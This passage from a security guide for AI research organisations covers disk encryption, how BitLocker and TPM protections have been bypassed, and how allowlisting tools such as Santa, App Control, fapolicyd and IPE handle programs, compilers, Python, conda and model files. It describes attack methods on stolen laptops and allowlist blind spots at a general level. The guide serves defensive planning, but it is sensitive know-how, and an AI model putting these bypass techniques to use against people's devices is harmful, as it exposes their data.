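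Perez suggests keeping at least one administrator's workstation out of the management system, so that a wipe of every enrolled device can't erase it. That workstation gets no automatic updates or health checks from the central server, so someone has to maintain it by hand. He also suggests storing the emergency logins on paper in a safe and rehearsing the recovery at least once a year.

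## What does disk encryption protect, and when does it fail?

Disk encryption can protect the data on a stolen laptop even if the thief keeps the laptop offline, whereas a management server can erase it only if it connects to the internet. How well encryption works depends mainly on what unlocks the drive and whether the machine is running when the thief takes it.

### The chain of keys

Disk encryption uses at least two keys. The data key, a long random number, encrypts everything the machine writes to the drive. An unlocking key encrypts the data key, so the drive holds only an encrypted copy of it. At startup the machine gets the unlocking key from a security chip, a password or both, recovers the data key, and then decrypts each piece of the disk as programs read it. When a researcher changes her password, the machine only has to re-encrypt the data key, not the several terabytes on the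 drive.

FileVault, the disk encryption system on Macs, combines the user's login password with a number built into the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that handles keys. According to Apple's *Intro to FileVault*, the Secure Enclave never exposes the keys directly to the main processor. The Eclectic Light Company's *FileVault and volume encryption explained* (2025) points out that a thief can't move the internal drive to another Mac and guess passwords there. Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* adds that the unlocking key also depends on measurements of the system software, which makes it harder to get the key by tampering with that software. External drives don't have these protections. Anyone can plug an external drive into another Mac and try passwords, so a drive that holds research data needs a strong password.

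BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption system, usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is either separate from the processor or built into it. In the default mode, called TPM-only, the TPM releases the unlocking key if the startup software looks unaltered, and the researcher types nothing until the login screen. An organisation can also require a PIN or a USB key at startup, but Compass Security, a security testing company, found that virtually all its customers used TPM-only mode.

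LUKS, the standard disk encryption system on Linux, normally requires a passphrase at startup and derives the unlocking key from it through a deliberately slow calculation, which slows down every guess. One drive can hold several encrypted copies of the data key, so a researcher and an administrator can have different passphrases. The usual setup doesn't use a TPM chip, so a thief can copy the drive and guess on as many computers as they can get. A long random passphrase makes guessing infeasible. Linux can use a TPM instead, with much the same strengths and weaknesses as BitLocker.

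### Four states of a stolen machine

| State | Where the data key is | What a thief can read |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On the drive, in scrambled form | Nothing, if startup requires a password or PIN. In TPM-only mode, switching the machine on unlocks the drive and brings up the login screen. |
| Hibernating | On the drive, in scrambled form; the contents of memory are on the encrypted drive too | The same as when off |
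| Locked or asleep | In memory, or under the Secure Enclave's control on a recent Mac | Nothing directly, but a flaw in the lock screen or a key taken from memory would expose the files |
| In use | The same as when locked | Everything the researcher can open |

The hibernation row applies only if the machine saves its memory to an encrypted part of the drive. Windows does this by default with BitLocker, but a badly configured Linux machine may save its memory, including the data key, unencrypted.

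In TPM-only mode, Windows unlocks the disk at start-up, before anyone logs in, so a thief who turns on a stolen laptop only has to get past the login screen. In November 2026 a researcher published a way to do this, called FastUnlock. TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker using only the screen* (2026) reported on 21 November that it worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with at least one online Microsoft account, and that Microsoft had not yet fixed it. Security analyst Will Dormann objected to calling it a BitLocker bypass, since Windows has already unlocked the disk by the time it asks for a login. He is right about the mechanism, but the files are exposed either way. A start-up PIN would probably protect a laptop that was off, but not one already at the lock screen.

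Most stolen laptops are probably asleep, because people close the lid and leave. Windows sleeps when idle by default, and waking it doesn't require the start-up PIN. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* therefore recommends that organisations facing skilled thieves disable sleep and have staff shut down or hibernate a device before it leaves their control. This advice is reasonable for a laptop on a trip, but shutting down or hibernating would stop an experiment running overnight.

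### How thieves get the key

Some attacks read the encryption key from memory. Memory chips keep their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, especially when cold, so a thief may be able to restart the machine and read what remains. Afonin (2026) writes in *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities* that a 2018 version of this attack still works on many sleeping laptops. Some ports and expansion slots also let a plugged-in device read memory directly. Newer PCs can block this, but the protection sometimes covers external ports and not slots inside the case, which can leave a GPU workstation with empty slots exposed.

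Other attacks intercept the key on its way from the TPM. In TPM-only mode, a TPM on a separate chip sends the unlocking key to the processor unencrypted, over wires on the circuit board. *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) describes a demonstration that took 43 seconds, not counting time to prepare the equipment, and used less than $10 of hardware. *BitLocker Overview* (2026), by the consultancy Wavestone, estimates that the equipment costs about €140. No software update can change the wiring, and Afonin estimates that the problem affects most business laptops sold between about 2016 and 2023. A TPM inside the processor has no exposed wires, but researchers have extracted secrets from the one in some older AMD processors, using cheap equipment and rare skills.

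Windows has had the most trouble with its boot and recovery software. The recovery tools sit on an unencrypted part of the drive so that they still work when the main part won't open, and Windows often unlocks the main part for them automatically. A thief who can trick these tools into running the wrong program gets the files without breaking the encryption. *BitUnlocker* (Leviev, 2025) describes four such flaws, which Leviev and a colleague found while working at Microsoft. Microsoft fixed them in July 2025.

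Those fixes left a gap, because a thief could start a patched machine with an older Microsoft program that still had a valid signature and contained the flaw. To block this, the machine's firmware must reject the certificate behind the old signatures, and Afonin reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had not yet enforced this widely. The certificate was due to expire in October, but firmware generally ignores expiry dates, so organisations should check that their machines reject the old software.

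More bypasses followed in 2026. Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists fixes for one published in April. In May someone published YellowKey, another attack through the recovery tools, before Microsoft had a fix. Microsoft offered a workaround on 19 May, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft provides mitigation for “YellowKey” BitLocker bypass flaw (CVE-2026-45585)* (2026) reported the full fix on 10 June. For those three weeks, an organisation that met RAND's two-day patching deadline was still exposed unless it had applied the workaround or required a PIN. UZCERT's *Is Windows BitLocker Protection No Longer Enough?* (2026), a notice from Uzbekistan's computer emergency team, reports that Microsoft fixed another bypass in July and that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack.

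A thief can avoid all this work by finding the recovery key, a spare that opens the drive when the normal method fails. BitLocker's has 48 digits, far too many to guess, but Windows often uploads a copy to the owner's Microsoft account or, on company machines, to Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of staff accounts. Afonin lists four administrator roles that can read these copies by default. One is Global Reader, which can't change anything. An intruder with such an account could collect the recovery keys for a whole company, though they would still need each laptop or a copy of its drive to use them. Requiring a second administrator to approve changes wouldn't prevent this, because the intruder only reads the keys.

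Macs have recovery keys too. Six Colors, a site about Apple products, reports that Apple now offers to store them in its Passwords app. An employer should probably keep the key for a work Mac rather than let it end up in a researcher's personal account.

Disk encryption also fails while BitLocker is suspended, whether someone suspends it or Windows does so during a major update. The drive then holds an unprotected key until the next successful start, so anyone who steals the machine before then can read the disk.

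### What a start-up PIN adds

When a start-up PIN is set, the TPM releases the unlocking key only after someone enters the correct PIN. Until then, an attacker can't intercept the key on its way from a separate TPM, and the published attacks on the boot and recovery software fail because the disk is still locked. Microsoft's YellowKey entry in MITRE's *Windows BitLocker Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the attack doesn't work against a TPM with a PIN. YellowKey's discoverer claims to have another method that does, but has released no details, according to Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-45585 YellowKey Unpatched Windows 11 BitLocker Bypass via WinRE*.

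Experts disagree about how much protection remains without a PIN. Afonin, whose employer Elcomsoft sells tools for extracting data from seized devices, calls TPM-only mode "close to decorative against any informed attacker" and says Microsoft never meant it to withstand physical access. Leviev, writing for Microsoft, says BitLocker's design assumes a thief with full physical access. In its guidance, Microsoft considers TPM-only mode sufficient against a thief with little skill or limited access, but recommends a PIN against a skilled thief with plenty of time. Someone who steals a particular AI researcher's laptop for its contents is likely to be the second kind.

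A six-digit PIN has only a million possibilities, so its strength comes from the TPM's limit on guesses. By default, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every ten minutes. Trying every PIN at that rate would take about 19 years.

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, November 2026) showed how to get around the limit on wrong PIN guesses on some PCs. A TPM built into the processor saves its count of wrong guesses on a memory chip elsewhere on the circuit board. The researchers reset the count by restoring an older copy, which let them keep guessing at about 34 PINs a minute on an Intel laptop. At that speed, trying every six-digit PIN would take 20 days. They found the PIN in their test in about seven minutes, but only because it was the 236th they tried.

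The attack requires opening the case, removing a chip and wiring in a custom board, which is well within the means of a state service or a good criminal laboratory. Six months earlier, Afonin had described a PIN on Intel machines with a built-in TPM as practically impossible to get past.

The simplest defence is a longer PIN. Two more digits make a hundred times as many possible PINs, which lengthens a 20-day attack to about five and a half years, and letters help even more. Werling and colleagues wrote that no supplier had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. AMD has since confirmed a flaw in its processor firmware and plans fixes for most affected chips by February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). AMD's fixes won't help the Intel laptop in the BitLocker test, because its weakness was in another company's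 memory chip.

### Why encryption doesn't stop an implant

A PIN of any length doesn't protect files from an implant on a running machine. The encryption layer decrypts a file for any program that the operating system allows to open it. Even on a Mac, where the Secure Enclave hides the keys, an implant running under the researcher's account doesn't need the keys to read those files.

A separate encrypted volume can help a little. If a researcher keeps old projects there and opens it only when needed, an implant can't read them while the volume is closed. But they are exposed whenever she opens it, and her current code and login tokens have to be accessible while she works.

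### Workstations that restart on their own

A startup PIN is inconvenient on a GPU workstation that runs experiments overnight. If an update restarts the workstation at 3 a.m., the experiment can't resume until someone comes in and enters the PIN. TPM-only mode avoids the delay, but the disk will also unlock automatically for a thief who steals the whole workstation and turns it on.

BitLocker Network Unlock is a better compromise for an office. The workstation contacts a company server over a network cable at startup and unlocks without a PIN if the server responds. Otherwise, it asks for the PIN. Linux has similar tools, such as Clevis and Tang. Afonin warns that someone who steals the server's private key could compromise every machine that relies on it, so the server needs careful protection. A thief inside the building could also start the workstation while it is still connected, so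 the room needs a good lock.

Someone can also unlock the machine remotely. Since macOS 26, a Mac with an Apple chip can accept the FileVault password over SSH after a restart, and administrators can set up something similar on Linux. This saves a trip to the office, but someone still has to be available to unlock the machine. Apple's version works only over Ethernet that doesn't require authentication, or over Wi-Fi that is open or uses a shared password. Many companies admit only recognised devices to their networks, so they would need a separate connection for these Macs.

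### The cost in disk speed

On a recent Mac, FileVault should have almost no effect on speed. The Mac encrypts its internal drive even when FileVault is off, so turning FileVault on only changes how the Mac protects the encryption key. A dedicated engine does the encryption, and Apple says it keeps up with the drive.

BitLocker and LUKS usually run on the main processor, so they can slow a very fast drive, particularly when a training job reads many small files. If the GPU is the bottleneck, the researcher may not notice the slowdown. It varies so much with the drive and the workload that a team should time its own training job with and without encryption. If the difference is large, the team could keep public datasets on an unencrypted second drive and still encrypt the code, credentials and results.

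## How does application allowlisting decide what may run?

Application allowlisting can keep a harmful program from starting on an unlocked laptop, which disk encryption can't do. The allowlisting software identifies each program as it launches and checks whether someone has approved it. Santa, a free tool for Macs, is a good example because its code and documentation are public.

### From Google to North Pole Security

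Santa began in 2014 as a side project at Google to protect the company's own Macs, and Google made the code public. Markowsky and White, who had both led work on Santa at Google, reported in their 2024 talk *Santa Past, Present, And Future* that most of the company's endpoints ran in lockdown mode, which blocks any program that nobody has approved. They said that maintaining the lists centrally wasn't feasible at that scale, so Google used "social voting", in which employees help decide what to approve.

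Google formed a dedicated Santa team in 2021. In 2024 Markowsky, White and other former Google engineers founded North Pole Security and started their own version of Santa. Google began directing people to that version in 2025, according to North Pole Security's *Forged at Google. Sharpened here*.

The company sells Workshop, a server for managing Santa, so it has a commercial interest in praising the tool. Google's experience suggests that a company full of programmers can work in lockdown mode, but we can't infer from it how many intrusions Santa stopped there.

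### One program launch on a Mac

Suppose a researcher opens a code editor that updated itself overnight. Before the editor starts, macOS sends Santa an authorization request through Apple's EndpointSecurity interface, and Santa must respond by a deadline. *Sinter*, a 2020 article by Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that built a similar tool, explains that macOS shuts down any security program that responds too late, because a slow check could otherwise freeze the computer. An early version of the consultancy's tool locked up a Mac when several large programs started in quick succession.

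Santa first identifies the file. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. It also reads the code signature, a cryptographic mark showing who issued the program and that nobody has altered it since. Santa then looks for a matching rule. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* lists five types, which Santa checks in this order:

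1. CDHash: a hash taken from the code signature, which identifies one signed version of a program.
2. Binary: a hash of the whole file.
3. Signing ID: the name a developer gives a program when signing it, combined with the developer's Team ID. It normally stays the same from version to version.
4. Certificate: the digital certificate that the developer used to sign the program.
5. Team ID: a ten-character code that Apple issues to each developer, which covers everything that developer signs for release.

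Santa checks narrow rules before broad ones and applies the first one that matches. An administrator can therefore approve everything from one publisher except its cloud storage app, or block a publisher and still allow one of its programs.

If no rule matches, Santa checks whether the file is in a blocked folder and then whether it is in an approved one. If it is in neither, the outcome depends on Santa's mode. In this case a rule for the editor's signing ID matches, so the editor opens. Santa caches the decision, which makes later launches faster.

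According to *Santa*, North Pole Security's introductory page for the project, Santa doesn't allow rules that block Santa itself or the certificate used to sign macOS's core programs, so administrators can't accidentally block the operating system.

Sometimes Santa can't finish checking a program before the deadline. By default it then allows the program, even in lockdown mode, according to North Pole Security's settings list, *Keys*. An organisation can set Santa to block the program instead, but ordinary programs may then fail to open when researchers' Macs are very busy.

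An attacker could also try to swap the file after macOS loads it and before Santa inspects it. Santa would then approve a harmless file while a harmful one ran. Trail of Bits described this problem in 2020 and asked Apple to solve it within macOS. Santa has had its own check since version 2026.9, and in lockdown mode it normally refuses a program if it can't confirm that the file it inspected is the one macOS loaded.

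Allowlisting is also less reliable against an intruder who already has administrator rights. According to the release notes in North Pole Security's *github northpolesec/santa 2026.3*, such an intruder could bypass versions of Santa before 2025.12. This is another reason to update promptly and remove standing administrator rights from laptops.

### Monitor, lockdown and standalone modes

In monitor mode, Santa records unknown programs and lets them run. It still blocks any program that a rule forbids, which is enough for the blocklist that RAND recommends at SL3. Lockdown mode blocks every unknown program, as RAND's stricter allowlisting at SL4 requires.

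Organisations often begin in monitor mode to learn which programs people use. The design software company Figma did this before moving its Macs to lockdown mode in stages, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. The records from monitor mode need review before they become an allowlist, because an implant already on a laptop would appear alongside legitimate software, and a tool that someone uses once a year might not appear at all.

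In standalone mode, Santa lets the researcher decide what may run. It pauses an unknown program until she approves it with a fingerprint, a security key or her password, and then creates a rule for it on that Mac. This could stop a program that malware tries to start in the background, since the request would surprise her. It would do much less against the fake profiling tool from the earlier example, because she downloaded that tool on purpose and would probably approve it.

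A temporary monitor mode lets a developer leave lockdown for a few minutes to finish an installation. The organisation decides who may use it and for how long. Any unknown program can start during those minutes, including one unrelated to the installation.

### What each type of rule lets through

A hash rule approves one exact file. An update changes the hash, so the new version won't start until someone adds the new hash to the list. An attacker can't alter an approved file without breaking the match. But if the list still includes an old version with a known flaw, the attacker may be able to bring that version back and exploit it.

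Some tools also have a different hash on every Mac. sysdesign-wiki, which summarizes Figma's account of its Santa rollout in *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), gives the example of the Python that comes with Anaconda, a popular collection of scientific software. The site explains that this Python is signed separately on each machine, so one hash rule can't cover the whole company.

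Signing ID rules take much less work to maintain because they normally keep matching after an update. They stop matching if the developer renames the program or moves to a different Apple developer account. Their main weakness is that they allow the developer's future releases, including a malicious update signed by an attacker who has taken over the developer's build system.

The same rule also approves old versions with known flaws. North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* describes how to refuse any version signed before a chosen date. The rule should use the timestamp from Apple's servers, because developers can set the other signing timestamp themselves. A date limit doesn't block a malicious update signed after that date.

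A certificate rule approves everything a developer signs with one certificate, and it stops matching when the developer switches to a new one. Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked. If a thief stole a developer's signing key and Apple revoked the certificate, Santa's rule would still approve programs the thief signed with that key, although macOS's own checks might block them.

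Team ID rules rarely break, but they approve every program that the publisher signs for release. Such a rule may be no broader than a signing ID rule if the publisher is a small company with one product, but a rule for a large publisher could allow remote-control software, debugging tools and old products that nobody maintains. An attacker could then use one of these programs for a purpose the security team never considered.

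Markowsky and White illustrated the difference with two programs from one developer, each with three versions. The developer changed certificates before the third version. A security team could approve all six versions with six file hashes, two signing IDs, two certificates or one Team ID. The reduction in rules is much larger across a whole company. According to sysdesign-wiki, Figma's company-wide list has only about 150 rules, based on signing IDs and Team IDs.

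Folder rules allow any program in a particular folder to run. They work for unsigned software and keep working after updates as long as the program doesn't move. But anyone who can write to the folder can add a program to it, so it is safer to approve folders that only administrators can change. Malware that runs under the researcher's account can write to her project folders, so approving those folders removes much of the protection.

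### Compiler rules

A researcher who writes in a compiled language creates new programs all day, and none of the rules above suits these programs well. Each build has a new hash and usually has no publisher's signature. Signing ID and Team ID rules don't match a build even if it is signed with an Apple development certificate, which programmers use for testing.

Santa can automatically approve newly compiled programs through a compiler rule, also called transitive allowlisting, but the feature is off by default. The security team marks a compiler as trusted, and when that compiler writes a new program file, Santa creates a rule approving the file. The approval lasts six months and applies only to the Mac that built the program, so a colleague who receives a copy can't run it under the same rule.

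A build often involves several programs, and North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* explains that the rule should cover whichever one writes the finished file last. On a Mac this is often the linker, which joins pieces of compiled code, but in some projects it is codesign, Apple's signing tool. Trusting codesign is risky because it can re-sign a program that came from somewhere else, and Santa may then approve the result as if the researcher had just built it.

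Even an ordinary compiler can be a problem, because Santa checks which program wrote a file but not whether the source code was safe. An intruder who can already run commands under the researcher's account may be able to compile a program that Santa will allow. An AI coding agent that compiles code from an untrusted source creates the same risk. A compiler rule therefore works best against malware that arrives already compiled.

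North Pole Security recommends narrowing these rules. For example, Santa can treat a tool as a compiler only when its command includes an instruction to produce a file, or only when a known development program started it. The first restriction prevents some accidental approvals, but an intruder can give the compiler the same instruction. The second is harder for an intruder to satisfy and is particularly useful for codesign, but it requires the paid Workshop server.

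Compiler rules can also fail because of timing. Figma found that they worked when developers built a program and then ran it, but not when a single command did both. Santa blocked the new program because it started before Santa had created its approval. Figma worked around this by separating the two steps or approving a limited set of folders.

Santa 2026.9 can pause a freshly compiled program for up to two seconds while it creates the approval. This should help with many builds that run a program right after compiling it, but it may not help if the build tool deletes the file almost immediately, because Santa has to read the file before approving it.

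### Three files on a research Mac

Suppose the researcher's Mac is in lockdown mode, and she tries to run three programs. The first is her signed editor, which has just updated from version 1 to version 2. The second is a command-line tool with no developer signature, which she downloaded from its author's website. The third is a small program she has just compiled.

The table shows what would happen if the security team used only one type of rule. In each case, the team has already approved version 1 of the editor and reviewed the command-line tool.

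| Rule type | Updated editor | Unsigned tool | Newly compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Doesn't run until the team adds version 2 | Runs, but its next version won't | Doesn't run |
| Signing ID | Runs | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Certificate | Runs if the developer used the same certificate | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Team ID | Runs | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Folder | Runs if it is in an approved folder | Runs if it is in an approved folder | Runs if it is in an approved folder |
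| Compiler | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Runs if a trusted compiler wrote it |

Macs with Apple chips require every native program to have at least an "ad hoc" signature, which can reveal damage to the file but doesn't identify a developer. The "unsigned" command-line tool may well have one, but it has no Team ID for Santa to match.

A folder rule is the only type of rule that could let all three programs run by itself. It is also the most dangerous if the researcher can write to the folder, because any malware she downloads there would run too. A better policy combines a signing ID rule for the editor, a hash rule for the reviewed tool and a narrow compiler rule for her own code.

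That policy would block the fake profiling tool, but it would also block a new, legitimate tool from another research group. Santa treats both as unknown, so someone has to work out which one is malicious.

### App Control for Business on Windows

App Control for Business, which is built into Windows, can control programs, drivers, and some scripts and libraries. Santa, by contrast, ignores scripts and doesn't check the libraries a program loads. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, which uses the product's former name, App Control restricts only drivers until an administrator extends the policy to other software.

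App Control on Windows checks its rules in a different order from Santa. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* explains that Windows first looks for any rule that blocks the file, however broad, and then for one that allows it. If it finds neither, it can use two automatic forms of approval, and it blocks anything that remains. An administrator can therefore approve a publisher and block one of its programs, as with Santa on a Mac, but can't block a publisher and allow one of its programs.

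Windows has similar hash, certificate and publisher rules, with some useful differences. One type combines the publisher, the program's original file name and a minimum version number. It allows updates but refuses old versions, which deals with the main problem of a plain signing rule. Hash rules ignore the file's signature, so a program still matches if someone re-signs it without changing anything else.

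By default, Windows checks folder permissions when a program starts and ignores a folder rule if ordinary users can write to the folder, which makes these rules safer. Organisations can switch this check off, but Microsoft warns them to be careful with wildcards if they do. It gives an example of a pattern for a system folder that also matches a program in a user's downloads.

The first automatic form of approval is for managed installers. An organisation chooses a trusted tool for distributing software, and Windows marks the files that tool installs as approved. This saves a lot of work, but an intruder who took over the tool, as intruders reportedly did with Intune at Stryker, might be able to install programs that Windows would automatically mark as approved.

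The second relies on reputation. Windows checks with Microsoft's cloud service, which uses AI models, whether a file is known to be good. Microsoft notes that this can cause trouble with programs that update themselves or create new program files while running. The service never approves drivers, so a GPU driver needs its own rule. Microsoft also advises against depending on the service for important software.

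Windows would treat the three programs from the Mac example much the same way. A publisher rule would cover the updated editor. The unsigned tool would need a hash rule, an approved folder or a good reputation. The newly compiled program is the hardest case because Microsoft's list of rule types has no direct equivalent of Santa's compiler rule, and a file created a minute ago is unlikely to have a reputation.

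Monitor mode, which Microsoft calls audit mode, lets unknown programs run but can still affect a machine. Some scripting tools may block code or run it with fewer privileges, and the computer may be slower because Windows doesn't reuse its earlier decisions in this mode. A research group should time a few normal jobs during the trial, but shouldn't assume the final policy will be as slow.

### fapolicyd and kernel enforcement on Linux

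The Linux background program fapolicyd, which comes with Red Hat Enterprise Linux, decides which files may run. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* explains that fapolicyd trusts whatever the system's package manager has installed. When the package manager updates an editor, it notifies fapolicyd of the new files, so nobody has to write a rule for each version.

Other software needs separate approval. A tool the researcher downloads into her own folder won't run, and neither will a program she has just compiled. In Red Hat's demonstration, fapolicyd blocks a standard system command that has been copied to a temporary folder, even though the copy is identical to the approved original. An administrator can add individual files to the trusted list or write a rule for a whole folder, with the same risks as on a Mac.

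By default, fapolicyd doesn't check whether a trusted file's contents have changed. An intruder who gained the right to overwrite system files could therefore replace an approved program with a malicious one. Red Hat offers three checks:

- Comparing file sizes is fast, but an attacker can make the replacement exactly the same size.
- Comparing SHA-256 hashes is much stronger and slows the system somewhat.
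- The third check uses hashes recorded by the Integrity Measurement Architecture, a part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). It needs extra setup and a compatible file system.

SHA-256 is probably the best starting point for a research workstation. The team can test it in permissive mode, the Linux term for monitor mode, and measure the delay it adds before turning on enforcement.

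Containers are a bigger obstacle. STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a copy of the US defence department's security guide for this version of Linux, warns that fapolicyd can cause problems when containers start or run. Each container has its own view of the machine's files, and fapolicyd doesn't account for this. The guide also warns that a badly configured policy may make the whole system unusable. Many researchers run containers every day, so a team should try its real experiments under fapolicyd before depending on it.

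Linux can also enforce rules inside the kernel, through systems such as Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE). IPE decides whether a file may run based on where it came from and how the system protects it. For example, it can allow only programs from a read-only disk image whose contents the kernel verifies, or only files with a valid signature from the organisation. A copy of a program in an unprotected folder fails the check, whatever its name.

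Debian's *ipe.rst*, a copy of the kernel's documentation, says that IPE works best on machines with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, and that general-purpose use is "a long-way off". Most Linux packages are signed, but the program files inside them usually aren't, so a normal package update would install files that IPE can't approve. IPE also can't verify code that a program generates in memory, or a script passed to an interpreter such as Python.

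IPE makes it harder for an intruder with administrator rights to change the rules, because a new policy needs a trusted signature. Administrators can still switch IPE to permissive mode while the machine is running, so the organisation has to restrict that power too. IPE isn't designed to stop attacks on the kernel itself or a malicious developer who has a valid signing key.

These limits make IPE a poor fit for a workstation where someone installs packages and compiles code every day. It would suit the Weight Enclaves in the draft SL5 standard much better, because they run only signed software.

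## Can allowlisting control Python code and programs compiled on the spot?

An allowlisting tool that checks programs only when they start can't distinguish a harmless Python script from a malicious one. When a researcher runs either script, the program that starts is the Python interpreter, which the security team has already approved.

Some interpreters pose less of a problem because they confine the code they run. A web browser, for example, keeps a website's JavaScript from reaching the user's files. The Linux kernel's *Executability check* (2024) contrasts this with Python scripts, which can make any request of the operating system. A malicious Python script can therefore copy a researcher's cloud token without starting a second program.

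Allowlisting still helps if the script needs a second program. If it downloads a compiled implant and tries to start it, the usual check applies. The developers of fapolicyd, the Linux allowlisting tool, see little difference between running a shell script and typing the same commands by hand, so they concentrate on checking the programs the script calls. This works fairly well because shell scripts do most of their work through other programs, but a Python script can do much more by itself.

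### Four ways to run code in Python

Suppose a researcher runs a Python script to test a new way to clean training data. The allowlisting tool checks Python's hash and signature, and Python then opens the script. The security team could also hash and approve the script, but she would need a new approval every time she changed a line.

Next, she types a few lines at Python's prompt to inspect the result. The typed code has no file to put on an allowlist. Her AI coding agent does much the same when it includes a snippet of Python in a command or pipes in text from another program.

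She then opens a notebook. The notebook software starts one Python process and sends it the text of each cell as she runs it. The allowlisting tool checks Python only when the process starts, though she may run two hundred cells after that. Approving the saved notebook wouldn't help much, because she can rewrite the cells and run them in any order.

One cell imports NumPy, a library for numerical work. Parts of NumPy are compiled machine code in library files, which Python loads into its own process without starting a new program. These files do have hashes, so an allowlisting tool can check them if it monitors library loads as well as program launches. Objective-See, which publishes research on Mac security, notes that attackers have long abused such libraries on Macs.

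Santa covers none of these four cases. North Pole Security's *Known limitations* explains that the developers decided managing scripts wasn't worth the work for administrators. Several applications also use temporary scripts, which Santa might block. The decision is reasonable for a tool that has to run on every Mac in a company, but on a research Mac it leaves most of the new code uncovered.

### How conda changes a file's hash

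Hash rules may not suit compiled libraries or Python itself, even though both are ordinary files, because conda, the package manager that comes with Anaconda, changes some files as it installs them.

Many compiled programs contain the full path of their installation folder. The builder of a conda package can't know where each researcher will install it, so the build uses a placeholder path, padded to 255 characters on macOS and Linux. According to conda's *Making packages relocatable*, conda replaces the placeholder with the real path during installation. In a compiled file, it fills the leftover space with null bytes so the file's length doesn't change.

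If Ana installs a package under `/Users/ana` and Ben installs it under `/Users/ben`, their copies of an affected file do the same thing but have different hashes. If Ana installs it again in another project's folder, that copy has a third hash. The security team can't rely on the hashes that come with the package either. *CEP 0034*, part of conda's package standard, requires a hash for every file, but conda may rewrite a file after the package's builder has recorded that file's hash.

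On Macs with Apple chips, the rewritten file also needs a new signature. Conda runs Apple's signing tool to add an ad hoc signature, according to its source code (Anaconda, 2012). This probably explains why Figma found that Anaconda's Python was signed differently on each Mac.

Not every file changes. prefix.dev's *What is a Conda package, actually?* explains that package builders convert many library paths to relative ones, which work in any folder. mamba, a faster alternative to conda, usually doesn't need to rewrite compiled files on Windows. An organisation could also install one shared environment in the same folder on every machine, which should make the rewritten files identical. But researchers often create a separate environment for each project because their projects need different versions of the same library.

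### GPU code compiled during a run

Machine-learning software also generates new code while it runs. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can analyse a model's operations, generate GPU code for them and compile it during the first steps of a training job. A change in the shape of the data may trigger recompilation hours later. Nobody can approve the compiled code in advance because it doesn't exist until the job is running.

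Python passes the GPU code to the GPU driver, which loads it onto the GPU. The operating system doesn't launch it as a program, so a check on program launches doesn't cover it. GPU code can't normally open files or network connections by itself, which reduces the risk.

However, the same process can also produce an ordinary compiled library for the main processor, which Python then loads. Santa doesn't check that library. Under fapolicyd's default policy on Linux, the library would be untrusted, so the training job could fail at its first step. Approving the folder where PyTorch stores compiled code would let the job run, but malware could write there too. Compiling everything beforehand on a guarded server is safer and may suit a finished training job, but it would make quick experiments very slow.

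Some software keeps its generated code in memory and never creates a file, so even IPE can't verify it.

### Containers

A container has its own copy of Python, its own libraries and often its own compiler. On a Mac or Windows laptop, Linux containers normally run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Santa can detect the program that runs the virtual machine but not the programs inside it.

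On a Linux workstation, fapolicyd can stop containers from starting. Red Hat's *fapolicyd default rule file 30-patterns.rules prevents starting containers* describes a customer whose container service failed because a default rule blocked it. The blocked program's location appeared in the log as a single slash instead of a full path. Red Hat's *IoP services fail when fapolicyd is enabled* reports a similar failure that happened every time in the company's own Satellite product.

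A better approach is to approve whole container images, the packages from which containers start. A company server can build an image from reviewed software and sign it, and workstations can refuse unsigned images. This controls which Python interpreter and libraries the researcher starts with. But she can still use that interpreter to run any script or notebook cell inside the container, and to add a library properly, she has to wait for a new image.

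### Model files that execute code

Some downloaded model files can run code when a researcher opens them, though researchers usually think of models as data. Python's pickle format stores an object with instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call functions. PyTorch's traditional model files use pickle, so a malicious one could run commands under the researcher's account while an allowlisting tool would detect only Python opening a file.

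Safetensors, a format developed by the AI company Hugging Face, avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a short description of their layout. Using it takes researchers little effort, and many published models already do. PyTorch has also made its own files safer to load. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it accepts only a restricted set of contents by default when it loads a pickle file. This can stop older files with custom objects from loading, and a researcher in a hurry may turn the restriction off.

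Neither change helps if a model comes with its own Python files, as models with unusual designs sometimes do. The researcher has to run those files to use the model, so they pose the same problem as any other script. Safer formats are still worth adopting because they make one common kind of download much less dangerous, though they don't cover any of the four cases from the researcher's morning.

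### What the partial remedies cover

Several tools can check more than the launch of Python. The table shows what each can do in the four cases.

| Remedy | Script file | Typed or piped code | Notebook cell | Compiled library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa's rule against inserted libraries (Mac) | No | No | No | Blocks one way of loading a library |
| App Control for Business (Windows) | Not with many versions of Python | Not with many versions of Python | Not with many versions of Python | Yes |
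| fapolicyd's default policy (Linux) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kernel check for scripts (Linux) | Yes, if Python uses it | Yes, if Python uses it | Only if the notebook software treats cells as typed code | Yes, if the library loader uses it |
| Python's own hooks (all systems) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covers loading, but not what the library does afterwards |

On a Mac, someone can start an approved program with a setting that inserts an extra library into it. North Pole Security's *Block DYLD injection* describes a Santa rule that blocks such launches, but suggests that organisations consider exempting developers' machines. Some debugging tools depend on the same setting, so a research group might well need the exemption. The rule doesn't affect ordinary Python imports, such as importing NumPy.

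#### Script enforcement on Windows

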